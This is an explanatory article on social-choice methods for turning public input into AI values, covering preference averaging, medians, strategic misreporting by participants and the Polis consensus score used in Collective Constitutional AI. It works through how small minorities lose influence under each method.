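# Do small minorities get a proportional say in AI values set by public input?

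## What a proportional say in an AI system's values means

Developers of AI systems have to decide how those systems should behave on questions where people disagree, such as whether to help write a satire of a religion or how to describe a contested war. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers still make many of these choices centrally. Some developers and researchers have begun to gather the public's views and turn them into a collective value specification, which is a statement or learned score of how an AI system should behave. In one such exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and changed the document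 in response to some of the disagreements.

People in any such pool will disagree, so whoever chooses how to combine their views also chooses who loses and how often.

Suppose 1,000 people answer 100 questions about how an AI system should behave. They form two groups, a majority of 950 and a minority of 50, and everyone within a group gives the same answers. The minority share, written α, is therefore 5%. The groups agree on 50 of the questions and want different answers on the other 50, which are the disputed cases. An outcome is proportional if the minority gets its way in a fraction α of the disputed cases, which here means 2.5 of the 50 on average, and sub-proportional if it gets its way in fewer.

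Real groups overlap, and their members differ among themselves. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, also assumed separate, uniform groups when they showed that one popular way of pooling values gives a minority less than its share. They argued that the problem remains when people within a group vary.

### Three ways to pool values

One way to pool values starts by giving each person a value vector, a list of weights for how much that person cares about each feature of an outcome. The best-known data for this come from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT and elsewhere opened in June 2016. A visitor sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and which can either stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 of these dilemmas,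 which vary nine factors, including the number of lives at stake, the characters' ages and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied a good deal. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, and the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

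The website's original purpose was to study people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed using its data to make decisions, in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. An algorithm fits a value vector to each person's comparisons.
3. The algorithm combines the individual vectors into one.
4. When a new dilemma comes up, the system uses that one vector to choose.

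Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome with 23 features, most of them counts of character types (how many girls, how many male athletes, how many dogs). An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. They assume that a person usually picks the higher-scoring outcome, and does so more reliably as the gap between the scores grows. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely. For the third step, they take the plain mean of everyone's weight vectors, which is preference averaging. In the running example, this gives 0.95 times the majority's vector plus 0.05 times the minority's, and that single vector determines the answers to all 100 questions.

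They averaged the individual models because a car in an emergency has only a split second, too little time to consult all 1,303,778 models they had fitted from 18,254,285 comparisons. To test this shortcut, they compared its choices on 3,000 test dilemmas with the results of an estimated vote among the individual models. With two options per dilemma, the choices matched 98.2% of the time. Averaging therefore reproduces the vote closely, but the vote itself doesn't give a minority a proportional say. When there are only two options, the one with more than half of the support wins, so a method that copied the vote perfectly would give the 50 people none of their 50 disputed cases.

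Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their proposal. About 14 comparisons per person is little evidence for estimating 23 weights. They also suggested that a mixture of several models might summarise a population better than a single one, which seems promising for a minority with a distinct outlook. Even so, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes averaging as a common approach in "virtual democracy", which automates decisions by predicting each person's preferences and feeding the predictions into a voting rule. Researchers also still use the data. For example, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as one voter with 24 learned weights.

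Language models mostly get their values in other ways. One is from a written list of principles, which developers call a constitution. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Constitutional AI. A developer first trains the model on responses revised using excerpts from the document, then applies reinforcement learning (training by reward) with feedback based on the document instead of human ratings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, that takes its principles from public deliberation.

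The other route is a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI system's responses. It learns from annotators, who compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If the annotators want different things, fitting one score to all their comparisons merges their preferences, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a vote. People can read a constitution and argue with it, as Beltoft and colleagues stress, but a reward model's values are not written down, so a minority that suspects it has lost out has no text to check.

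### Four meanings of "proportional"

The most direct measure is the share of disputed cases a group wins, and "proportional outcome" refers to that share here. Bachmann and colleagues give a general version, in which a group that makes up x% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x% of all decisions. They add that the exact formulation depends on how people express their preferences and on the kind of decision.

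One simple way to measure a proportional say in a constitution is to count principles. If the document has 40 of them, a 5% minority would get two. Voting theorists call choosing a fixed number of items from a longer list multi-winner voting, and they have developed detailed standards of fairness for it. Under one family of standards, justified representation, every large enough group with shared approvals is entitled to a number of approved outcomes that grows with its size.

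A third measure uses the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Proportion could then mean that a 5% minority's answer comes up 5% of the time. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the probability of each group's favourite response by the group's share of the population. The smallest of these ratios is the PPA level (for "population-proportional alignment"). A level of 1 is perfect proportion. A system that always gives the majority's response has a level of 0, because the minority's ratio is 0 divided by 0.05. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* lists a related goal, distributional pluralism, among three ways of building diverse values into AI.

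Finally, one could measure satisfaction by giving each person one point for every question the system answers the way they wanted, then calculating the minority's share of all the points.

These measures can disagree badly. The table applies them to the running example, with a 40-principle constitution in the first two rows.

| What happens | Minority's share of the principles | Disputed cases the minority wins | Minority's share of total satisfaction |
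|---|---|---|---|
| The minority supplies two principles, which settle no disputed case | 5% | 0 of 50 | 2.6% |
| The minority supplies two principles, which settle ten disputed cases in its favour | 5% | 10 of 50 | 3.4% |
| Each disputed case has a 5% chance of going the minority's way | no constitution | 2.5 of 50 on average | about 2.8% |
| The minority wins half of the disputed cases | no constitution | 25 of 50 | 5% |

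A proposal by Beltoft and colleagues could lead to the situation in the first row. They suggest that a constitution record lasting disagreements by printing a main formulation and one or more minority formulations, all with equal standing in the document. They leave the model's behaviour on these points to later stages, and one option they mention is for the model to follow the main formulation by default. Under that option, a minority could have plenty of text and still lose every disputed case, unless someone configured the system differently.

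The third row shows an average, and the actual result can be far from it. If the system draws separately for each question, the minority has about an 8% chance of winning none of them. If a single draw settles all 50 disputes, the minority has a 5% chance of winning them all and a 95% chance of winning none. Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person drawn at random from the population, works this way when the developer draws only once. It is also strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

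The satisfaction column gives each person one point for every question answered the way that person wants. With 2.5 wins, each minority member gets 52.5 points and each majority member gets 97.5. The minority collects 2,625 of the 95,250 points, or about 2.8%, hardly more than the 2.6% it gets when it loses every dispute. Its share reaches 5% only when its average member is as satisfied as the average majority member, which takes 25 wins, ten times the proportional number. So a developer who promised a minority its "share of satisfaction" would be promising equality between people, a far more demanding standard than a proportional share of the disputes. The points also count every question equally, though a minority might well prefer two wins on questions that matter deeply to it over ten on matters of tone.

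### Where a share can get lost

Bachmann and colleagues find openings for collective input at every stage of an AI system's development, from the decision to build it to the information it draws on at runtime. A minority can lose influence at any of these stages, starting with the choice of whom to ask. Visitors to the Moral Machine selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues warn that the sample may not match each country's population; they describe it as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy public. If members of the 5% minority are half as likely as others to take part, they make up about 2.6% of respondents before anyone combines the answers. Even a random panel, if it has only 20 people, has a 36% chance of including nobody from the minority.

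Next, someone has to write down what people said. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues showing that AI-written summaries systematically underrepresent minority perspectives, and that the order of the inputs affects the result. Human drafters can also put minorities at a disadvantage. Beltoft and colleagues want the same body to draft both the main and the minority formulations, because they expect the minority's versions to be worse if separate drafters write them.

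The next step is to merge conflicting judgments. Kim and colleagues consider a case with two responses and two groups of almost equal size. Standard RLHF, with no restraint on the optimisation, always produces the response that the slightly larger group prefers, as does Nash learning from human feedback, a game-theoretic alternative. Information about the size of each group may be lost even earlier. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce annotators' judgments to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model. After that, a split of 950 to 50 looks the same as a split of 501 to 499.

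Finally, the minority's share depends on how hard the developer optimises. In RLHF, the developer usually limits how far training can move the system away from its starting model. Halpern and colleagues note that if the developer loosens this limit, even a small gap between the scores of two responses can shift a large amount of probability to the higher-scoring one. So even if the reward model accurately reflects the minority's 5%, the trained system could end up almost never giving the minority's answer.

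### Proportion and majority rule

Majority rule is the obvious alternative, and it has several advantages. It counts every person equally, and it satisfies what Bachmann and colleagues call the majority criterion, under which an option that more than half of the voters put first should win. It also pleases more people, since each dispute decided in the minority's favor satisfies 50 people and disappoints 950. On the points scheme above, a proportional outcome scores 2,250 points less than majority rule, out of 97,500.

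The main argument for proportion is that the same people lose repeatedly. Losing one vote is a normal part of living with other people, but in the running example the same 50 people lose all 50 votes, and they would keep losing for as long as the specification stayed in force. Bachmann and colleagues connect this with research on temporal fairness, which examines whether a series of decisions systematically disregards some group. What the minority loses is also a concern. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a system can reflect majority values while imposing serious burdens on minorities, and it treats people's preferences as evidence about what an AI system should do, not as the final standard. On that view, even proportion might be the wrong target, since 2.5 wins in 50 could be far too few if the disputes concern the minority's basic protections.

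A developer can balance proportionality against majority choice using an adjustable setting in Kim and colleagues' method. At one end, the system's responses follow the groups' population shares as closely as the comparison data allow. At the other, it picks the response that beats every alternative in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one. Moving the setting towards one principle means giving up some of the other.

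## Why averaging value vectors gives a minority less than its share

Preference averaging gives a minority less than a proportional say. In the running example, the minority supplies 5% of the averaged vector, but Feffer and colleagues showed that it wins fewer than 5% of the disputed cases, even when everybody reports their values honestly. When people report strategically, the minority can win none.

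### The model

The model has two uniform groups, like those in the running example. Each group's value vector is an arrow from a common starting point, with one coordinate per feature. Every arrow has length 1, so the groups can differ only in direction. The angle between the arrows, θ, measures how far apart the groups are. Their values are identical at 0°, unrelated at 90°, and opposite at 180°.

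A case is a choice between two outcomes. Subtracting one outcome's features from the other's gives a difference vector, and a group's choice depends only on whether this vector points towards or away from the group's value vector. The model assumes that difference vectors are equally likely to point in any direction.

The angle between two groups' value vectors determines how often they disagree. Each group has a dividing line, at right angles to its value vector, between the differences it likes and those it dislikes. If the value vectors are θ apart, so are the dividing lines. The groups disagree about any difference that falls between the lines, in one of two opposite wedges that are each θ wide. Together the wedges cover 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so the groups disagree on a fraction θ/π of all cases, or θ/180 with θ in degrees. In the running example they disagree on 50 questions in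 100, so their vectors are 90° apart.

The averaged vector lies between the majority's and the minority's, at an angle φ from the majority's. By the same reasoning, the system goes against the majority in a fraction φ/π of all cases, and each of those is a dispute that the minority wins. Dividing by the dispute rate, θ/π, gives the share of disputes that the minority wins, φ/θ.

To find φ, lay the majority's vector along a horizontal axis. The majority contributes 1 − α to the average, all of it horizontal. The minority contributes α cos θ horizontally and α sin θ vertically. So

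tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

With α at 5% and θ at 90°, tan φ is 0.05/0.95 and φ is about 3.0°. The minority wins 3.0/90 of the disputes, or 3.3%. That is about 1.7 of the 50 disputes, compared with 2.5 if its share were proportional.

Suppose 95% of people care only about how funny a satire is, and the other 5% only about how respectful it is. The averaged vector puts a weight of 0.95 on humour and 0.05 on respect. When one draft is funnier and the other more respectful, the respectful draft wins only if its lead in respect is more than 19 times the other's lead in humour. The minority therefore wins the disputes that the majority hardly cares about. That is still better than a separate majority vote on each case, which would give the minority nothing.

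### How the shortfall grows

The table below is calculated from the model of Feffer and colleagues, who graph the same pattern. The last column gives the fraction of its proportional share that a very small minority gets.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 1% minority | By a 5% minority | By a 10% minority | By a 40% minority | Fraction of its due a tiny minority keeps |
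|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 0.96% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 39.8% | 95% |
| 60° | 33% | 0.83% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 39.0% | 83% |
| 90° | 50% | 0.64% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% | 64% |
| 120° | 67% | 0.42% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 41% |
| 150° | 83% | 0.19% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 25.5% | 19% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A minority whose values are close to the majority's loses little from averaging. At 30°, a 5% minority wins 4.8% of disputes. At 150°, it wins only about a fifth of its proportional share. It also wins fewer disputes in total than a more moderate minority of the same size. Out of 100 questions, a 5% group at 150° disputes 83 and wins 0.9, while one at 90° disputes 50 and wins 1.7.

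The last column comes from letting α shrink in the formula. The bottom of the fraction, 1 − α + α cos θ, approaches 1. The angle φ becomes so small that, in radians, it practically equals its own tangent, so φ is about α sin θ. The minority's share of the disputes is then about

α · (sin θ)/θ.

In the model, the factor for very small groups, (sin θ)/θ, doesn't depend on group size. A minority that shrinks from 5% to 1% to 0.1% therefore loses influence roughly in proportion to its numbers, and there is no threshold below which averaging ignores it. But small groups keep the smallest fraction of their proportional share. At 150°, a 40% minority keeps 64% of its proportional share and a 5% minority keeps 21%, while the fraction never falls below 19%, however small the group.

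### A straight line where an arc is needed

Averaging gives a small minority less than its share because decisions depend on the angle of the average vector, which doesn't change in proportion to the minority's size. If the minority is a fraction α of the population, the average lies a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the tip of the majority's vector to the tip of the minority's. To win a fraction α of the disputes, the minority needs the average to lie a fraction α of the way round the arc. Seen from the centre, equal steps along the line cover less angle near its ends than near its middle, because the ends are further away and the line is more slanted there. A small minority moves the average only a short way from the majority's end, so the average turns by less than a fraction α of the angle.

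The same effect appears when the minority's vector is split into two parts. One part is perpendicular to the majority's vector and turns the average. The other is parallel to it and only changes the average's length, which doesn't affect any decision. As the groups approach direct opposition, more of the minority's weight goes into changing the length, and at 180° all of it does.

An alternative is to average along the arc instead. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies such an average, the "angular mean", which is the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's vectors. For two groups, it is the φ that minimises (1 − α)φ² + α(θ − φ)², which is φ = αθ, so the minority wins exactly a fraction α of the disputes. A developer can therefore use one fixed, inspectable set of weights and still give the minority its proportional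 share, at least when people are honest and the model's assumptions hold. No formula for the angular mean is known, so it has to be found by a computer search, which can in principle fail but usually works when it starts from the ordinary mean.

For any number of groups, Baharav and colleagues prove that each group agrees with the system on at least its population share of all pairwise comparisons, disputed or not, which is a weaker guarantee than a proportional outcome. This standard is easy to meet when people have much in common. In the running example, the minority is entitled to agree with 5% of the answers, and the 50 undisputed questions alone give it 50%. By this standard, the ordinary mean fails a 5% minority only if the groups' vectors are more than about 171° apart. In the worst case, when the groups are exact opposites, Baharav and colleagues show that the minority agrees with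 the mean on none of the comparisons.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The assumption that most plainly fails in practice is that all the vectors are equally long. Noothigattu and colleagues average the fitted vectors without first scaling them to the same length. In their statistical model, a longer vector belongs to someone who picks the higher-scoring outcome more reliably, so length roughly measures how strongly or consistently a person feels.

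If the minority's vector is r times as long as the majority's, the formula becomes tan φ = αr sin θ / (1 − α + αr cos θ). In the running example, doubling the length of the minority's vector raises its share of the disputes from 3.3% to 6.7%, and halving it lowers the share to 1.7%. To reach 5%, the minority needs a vector about 1.5 times as long as the majority's at 90°, and about four times as long at 150°. So a minority that feels strongly enough can get more than its share, while one that feels less strongly than the majority gets even less than the table shows.

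A group might reasonably get more say on what matters most to it, but the vector lengths fitted to the Moral Machine data are a poor guide to intensity. With fewer comparisons per person than weights, some vector will usually fit all of a person's answers, and the fit then keeps improving as the vector grows. Its final length therefore depends largely on where the fitting procedure stops. If people always choose the higher-scoring option, no amount of data would reveal intensity because, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, their choices depend only on the direction of their vectors.

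Variation within a group also affects the result, because vectors that point in somewhat different directions partly cancel, making the group's mean shorter than 1. If both groups are equally scattered around their central directions, both means shrink by the same factor and the table still holds for those directions. This supports the claim by Feffer and colleagues that the problem persists when group members vary, but a united minority facing a divided majority does better than the table shows. If the majority's members differ so much that their mean has length 0.5, a united 5% minority at 90° wins 6.7% of its disputes with the majority's central direction. A scattered minority facing a united majority does worse than the table shows.

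The assumption that cases are spread evenly in every direction may matter most. The minority wins only the disputes that the majority is nearly indifferent about. These form a thin slice, 3° wide in the satire example, and the minority's actual share depends on how many real cases fall in it. If most disputed drafts were almost equally funny, the minority could win most of them. But most Moral Machine features are counts of characters. If humour and respect were whole-number counts from zero to five, no lead in respect could be 19 times a lead in humour, and the minority would win nothing. Baharav and colleagues defend the even spread as natural in many settings, such as when the features are independent percentiles, and report that the angular mean held up well in experiments with other distributions. Strictly speaking, though, independent percentiles fill a cube, so they aren't spread evenly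 in every direction.

An uneven spread can also cause trouble earlier, when a single linear reward model learns from pooled comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that comparisons in common directions, or between very different responses, can have more influence on the result. The trained model can then rank one response above another even though everyone prefers the second. They prove that this cannot happen if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths. They also doubt that majority rule is the right ideal here, because it makes the result jump from one group's vector to the other's as the first group's share falls past 50%. They suggest that something in between may be preferable in many applications.

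Baharav and colleagues compared five ways of combining preferences on three real datasets, including the Moral Machine's. People's vectors pointed in fairly similar directions, and all five methods easily met the all-comparisons standard. When the researchers selected subsets of people who disagreed more, the angular mean was substantially more proportional than the ordinary mean. The loss from honest averaging may therefore be slight for a typical population. Groups whose values run against the majority's on most questions have the most to lose, and a dataset-wide average would easily hide a small group like that.

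### When people report strategically

So far, each group has reported its true vector. Suppose instead that each group can report any vector of length 1 and wants the average to point as close as possible to its own true direction.

A minority can turn the average only so far, whatever vector it reports. The majority contributes a vector of length 1 − α and the minority adds one of length α in any direction, so the tip of the average lies on a circle of radius α around the tip of the majority's contribution. The average turns furthest when it lies along a line from the origin that just touches this circle. The angle between the average and the majority's report is then arcsin(α/(1 − α)), or 3.02° for a 5% minority. To achieve this, the minority has to report a vector at right angles to the resulting average, about 93° from the majority's report.

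A minority can gain by misreporting its values if the majority reports honestly. When the groups are 30° apart, an honest minority turns the average by 1.4°. If it claims to be 93° away, it turns the average by 3.0° and wins about 10% of the disputes, twice its proportional share. When the groups are 150° apart, the minority does best by reporting a more moderate vector than its true one, because so much of the true vector's weight goes into shortening the average. This raises its share of disputes won from 1.1% to 2.0%. At 90°, the minority gains almost nothing by misreporting, because its honest vector is already close to the best one it could report.

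Misreporting is much more powerful for the majority. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true vector exactly. In the running example, the majority does this by tilting its report about 3° away from the minority's. It keeps nearly all its weight on humour and claims a slight dislike of respectful satire, with a weight of about −0.05. The minority's contribution cancels the tilt, and the majority wins all 50 disputes.

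A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is a pair of definite reports from which neither group can gain by switching. The majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium, because if it were losing any, it could gain by switching to the report that wins them all. The minority's equilibrium report is at right angles to the majority's true vector. In the running example, this report is truthful, and the minority still loses every dispute.

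Feffer and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists exactly when θ is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). Beyond that angle, the groups are nearly opposite. If the majority leans away from the minority on one side, it moves closer to the minority's true vector from the other side, and the minority does better to pull from there. The majority then has to lean the other way, and the two groups keep switching sides without reaching an equilibrium.

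The next table, another calculation from their results, shows how rarely a small minority escapes the equilibrium.

| Minority share | Furthest the minority can turn the average | An equilibrium exists below | Dispute rate at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6° | 179.4° | 99.7% |
| 5% | 3.0° | 177.0° | 98.3% |
| 10% | 6.4° | 173.6° | 96.5% |
| 25% | 19.5° | 160.5° | 89.2% |
| 40% | 41.8° | 138.2° | 76.8% |
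| 49% | 73.9° | 106.1° | 58.9% |

Unless a 5% minority disagrees with the majority on more than 98% of all cases, there is an equilibrium in which it wins nothing. Even above that threshold, if the majority leaned the wrong way and the minority took full advantage, the average would end up at most about 6° from the majority's true vector. The minority would then win 3.4% of the disputes, still less than its 5% share.

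Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group don't have to coordinate to misreport their values, as long as each of them knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. Someone answering 13 dilemmas on a research website knows neither and has little reason to lie. The incentive to lie would be stronger if a company announced that a survey would set its system's values, published the running average and let organised groups take part.

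The danger remains when people answer comparisons, which is how most people would take part. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single annotator who answers as if they had different values can, in the worst case, make one existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly. In the paper's example, the annotator overstates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about.

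The limit on vector length gives everyone some protection. Without a limit, one person can move an ordinary average anywhere, as El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. With unit vectors, one person in 1,000 can turn the average by less than 0.06°.

The model of Feffer and colleagues is unstable because only a vector's direction counts. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies plain averages, where each participant wants the result to be close to a target point and reports must stay within fixed bounds. An equilibrium always exists in this setting. If everyone's targets differ, all participants except at most one exaggerate as far as the bounds allow, and any participant who stops short gets exactly the result they wanted.

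With two groups, their result again favours the majority. If the majority's target is 0 and a 5% minority's is 1, on a scale from −1 to 1, the minority reports 1, the majority reports about −0.053, and the average is 0. The minority moves the average away from the majority's target only when the majority can't exaggerate enough to offset it. If the targets are −1 and 1, the majority can't report anything lower than its target, so the average is −0.9, which is 5% of the way to the minority's target.

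The same tactic works against the angular mean. If the minority reports a vector 90° from the majority's true one, the majority can report a vector 4.7° further away, so that the point 5% of the way along the arc from its reported vector to the minority's is the majority's true vector. The angular mean is therefore proportional only when participants report honestly.

### Medians stop the lying but favour the majority

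Besides random dictatorship, which is proportional in their model, Feffer and colleagues consider replacing the mean with a median. In one dimension, a median is hard to manipulate. Someone above the median who wants a higher result cannot raise it by reporting a higher number, and reporting one below the median can only lower it. There are two common ways to extend the median to vectors.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reported vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug-of-war in which each person pulls the result towards their own vector with the same force, however far away they are. Moving a report directly away from the result therefore changes nothing, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) observes. People can still gain by changing the direction of their pull,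 so the geometric median isn't strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that there is no general limit on how many times closer a person can bring the result to their target by misreporting, though large gains require unusual arrangements of votes. In the running example, the result stays at the majority's vector whatever the minority reports, because 50 people are pulling against 950.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. If 950 out of 1,000 people report the same vector, the middle value of every weight is theirs, so the result is exactly the majority's vector. The other 50 people cannot change it by lying, even together, and no majority member wants to. The rule is therefore strategyproof in this model, but only because the minority's reports have no effect. The minority wins none of its 50 disputes even when everyone is honest, whereas the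 mean with honest reports would have given it 1.7. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the median might be considered worse than the mean for this reason.

Two complications arise when people within the majority differ, and one slightly favours the minority. Suppose the majority's weights on some feature follow a bell curve and the 50 minority members all lie far out on one side. The overall median then moves towards them by about 0.07 of the curve's standard deviation, however far out they are.

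The coordinate-wise median also loses its protection against lying when only direction counts. For example, suppose three people have two-feature vectors that point at 60°, −60° and 10°. If all three report honestly, the median points at about 19°. If the third person reports 5° instead, it points at almost exactly 10°, which is what that person wanted.

Kleine Buening and colleagues have adapted the coordinate-wise median to RLHF. Their method fits a separate reward function to each annotator's comparisons, takes the median of each weight, and trains the system on a cautious version of the result that allows for uncertainty in the estimates. It is approximately strategyproof if the data are good enough and the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. They prove that without such conditions, the average satisfaction a fully strategyproof method delivers can be as low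 as 1/k of the best achievable, where k is the number of annotators. They judge methods by that average and don't examine how satisfaction is divided between groups. With 950 like-minded annotators out of 1,000 and plenty of data from each, the median weights would again be the majority's.

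## How a public consultation becomes a list of principles

A written constitution avoids the shortfall that comes from averaging value vectors, because it doesn't use them. But someone still has to choose which of the public's suggestions go into the document, and the rule for choosing determines how much a small group can get into it. In the best-documented case, in 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result.

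Their selection rule gave any group that the software identified, however small, something close to a veto. Small groups that the software missed had very little say. The rule did not reserve a share of the principles for any group.

### Who took part

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that a survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools could not balance the sample by race.

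Two screening questions limited participation to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having both read about and discussed generative AI, so the filter probably excluded far more than the other 42%. It would have reduced the number of participants from any group that follows technology news less than average.

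The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, and could stop after 40. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. It also removed some that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". At the average rate, a group making up 5% of the participants would have contributed about 56 statements, of which about 14 would have survived. So a small group had a fair chance of having the other participants see its ideas, as long as the moderators didn't remove unfamiliar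 ideas as irrelevant.

### Finding the opinion groups

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to their votes. Each person had voted on only about 14% of the statements, so the software first fills in the missing votes. It then uses principal components analysis to find the directions in which people's votes differ most, and places everyone on a flat map using the top two. A method called k-means clustering then groups people who are close together on the map. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains in *K-means* that the software tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that fits the data best. Here the best fit was two groups, with 708 and 386 members.

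Those groups add up to 1,094 people, 92 more than the 1,002 participants. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the post that announced the results, explains that the figure showing the groups used the raw data, before the researchers removed invalid participants. The reported average of 34 votes per person probably also comes from the raw data. Dividing 38,252 votes by 1,002 people gives 38, whereas an average of 34 implies about 1,125 people. That would fit a raw total that includes some people who cast too few votes for Polis to group them, usually fewer than seven according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold*. The calculations below use the published groups of 708 and 386.

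In the running example, Polis would find the minority of 50 easily, because nothing else divides people. Real populations divide along many lines, and a two-dimensional map can show only the largest divisions. A division's size depends on how evenly it splits people and how many questions it affects. When 5% of people differ from everyone else on a question, the variance of the votes is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. When the split is 65 to 35, the variance is about 0.23. The same 65–35 division on just 11 questions therefore accounts for more variance than a 5% group's disagreement with everyone else on 50 questions. Two such divisions, if they were unrelated to each other and to the small group, would take up both dimensions of the map, and the small group's members would be spread among the larger groups.

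### What the score does to a small group

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. A statement's score is the fraction of votes on it that were "agree" in each opinion group, multiplied together. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.72. Each group's total includes "pass" votes, so someone who is unsure lowers the score as much as someone who objects. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

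The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the score as a guard against the tyranny of the majority, because a small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low even if everyone else supports it. This only works if the software recognises the small group as a group.

Suppose 55 of the 1,094 people (5%) reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The table gives the statement's score for different placements of those 55, and how many objectors it would take to push the score below the cut-off.

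| Where the software places the objectors | Score with 55 objectors | Adopted? | Objectors needed to block the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group of 708 | 0.92 | Yes | 197 (18% of everyone) |
| Across both groups, in proportion to their sizes | 0.90 | Yes | 164 (15%) |
| In the group of 386 | 0.86 | Yes | 107 (10%) |
| In a third group of their own | 0 | No | 16 (1.5%) |

If the 55 formed their own group, 16 of them could overrule the other 1,078 participants, while 196 people inside the largest group could not overrule the rest. This difference does not depend on how strongly the objectors feel or how much the statement would affect them.

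These figures assume that everyone voted on every statement. In practice, only about seven of the 55 would have voted on a typical one. If the 55 formed their own group, two "disagree" or "pass" votes among those seven would be enough to block the statement, so a small group's veto would rest with the few members who happened to see it. The Computational Democracy Project suggests correcting for sparse data by adding one to the number of "agree" votes and two to the total. If all seven voted against, the group's fraction would then be 1/9 instead of 0, still far too low for the statement to pass.

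Most statements also had some opponents elsewhere, which gives an undetected group a little more influence. If the 55 are in the larger group, their united opposition changes the result only when about 85% to 88.5% of everyone else agrees. Below that range the statement fails anyway, and above it the statement still passes.

Even when the software finds a small group, its members' votes affect the score very differently from everyone else's. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 of them approve of. If both groups approve at the same rate, the score is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The score is highest, at 0.43, when 30 approvals come from each group (everyone in the smaller group but only 43% of the larger one). Among equally popular statements, the ranking therefore favours those that suit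 the smaller group. In the running example, if Polis separated the 950 from the 50, one minority member's objection to an otherwise unanimous statement would lower its score by 0.02, 19 times as much as a majority member's would.

This gives the minority a great deal of power to block statements but none to enact its own. Suppose each of the 50 disputes in the running example produces two opposing statements, one from each side. If Polis places the minority in its own group, both statements score 0 because each has no support in one of the groups, and the constitution contains neither side's statement on any of the 50 disputes. If Polis instead splits the majority, producing groups of 650 and 350 with the minority in the larger one, every majority statement scores 0.92 and every minority statement scores 0, so the majority wins all 50 disputes. A proportional outcome would give the minority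 2.5 of the disputes, but it wins none under either grouping.

A veto may still be worth having for a minority that mainly wants to be left alone, since it might prefer no rule to a hostile one. But leaving a question out of the constitution doesn't make the model neutral on it. The model's behaviour will then depend on its other principles and the rest of its training, which may favour either side.

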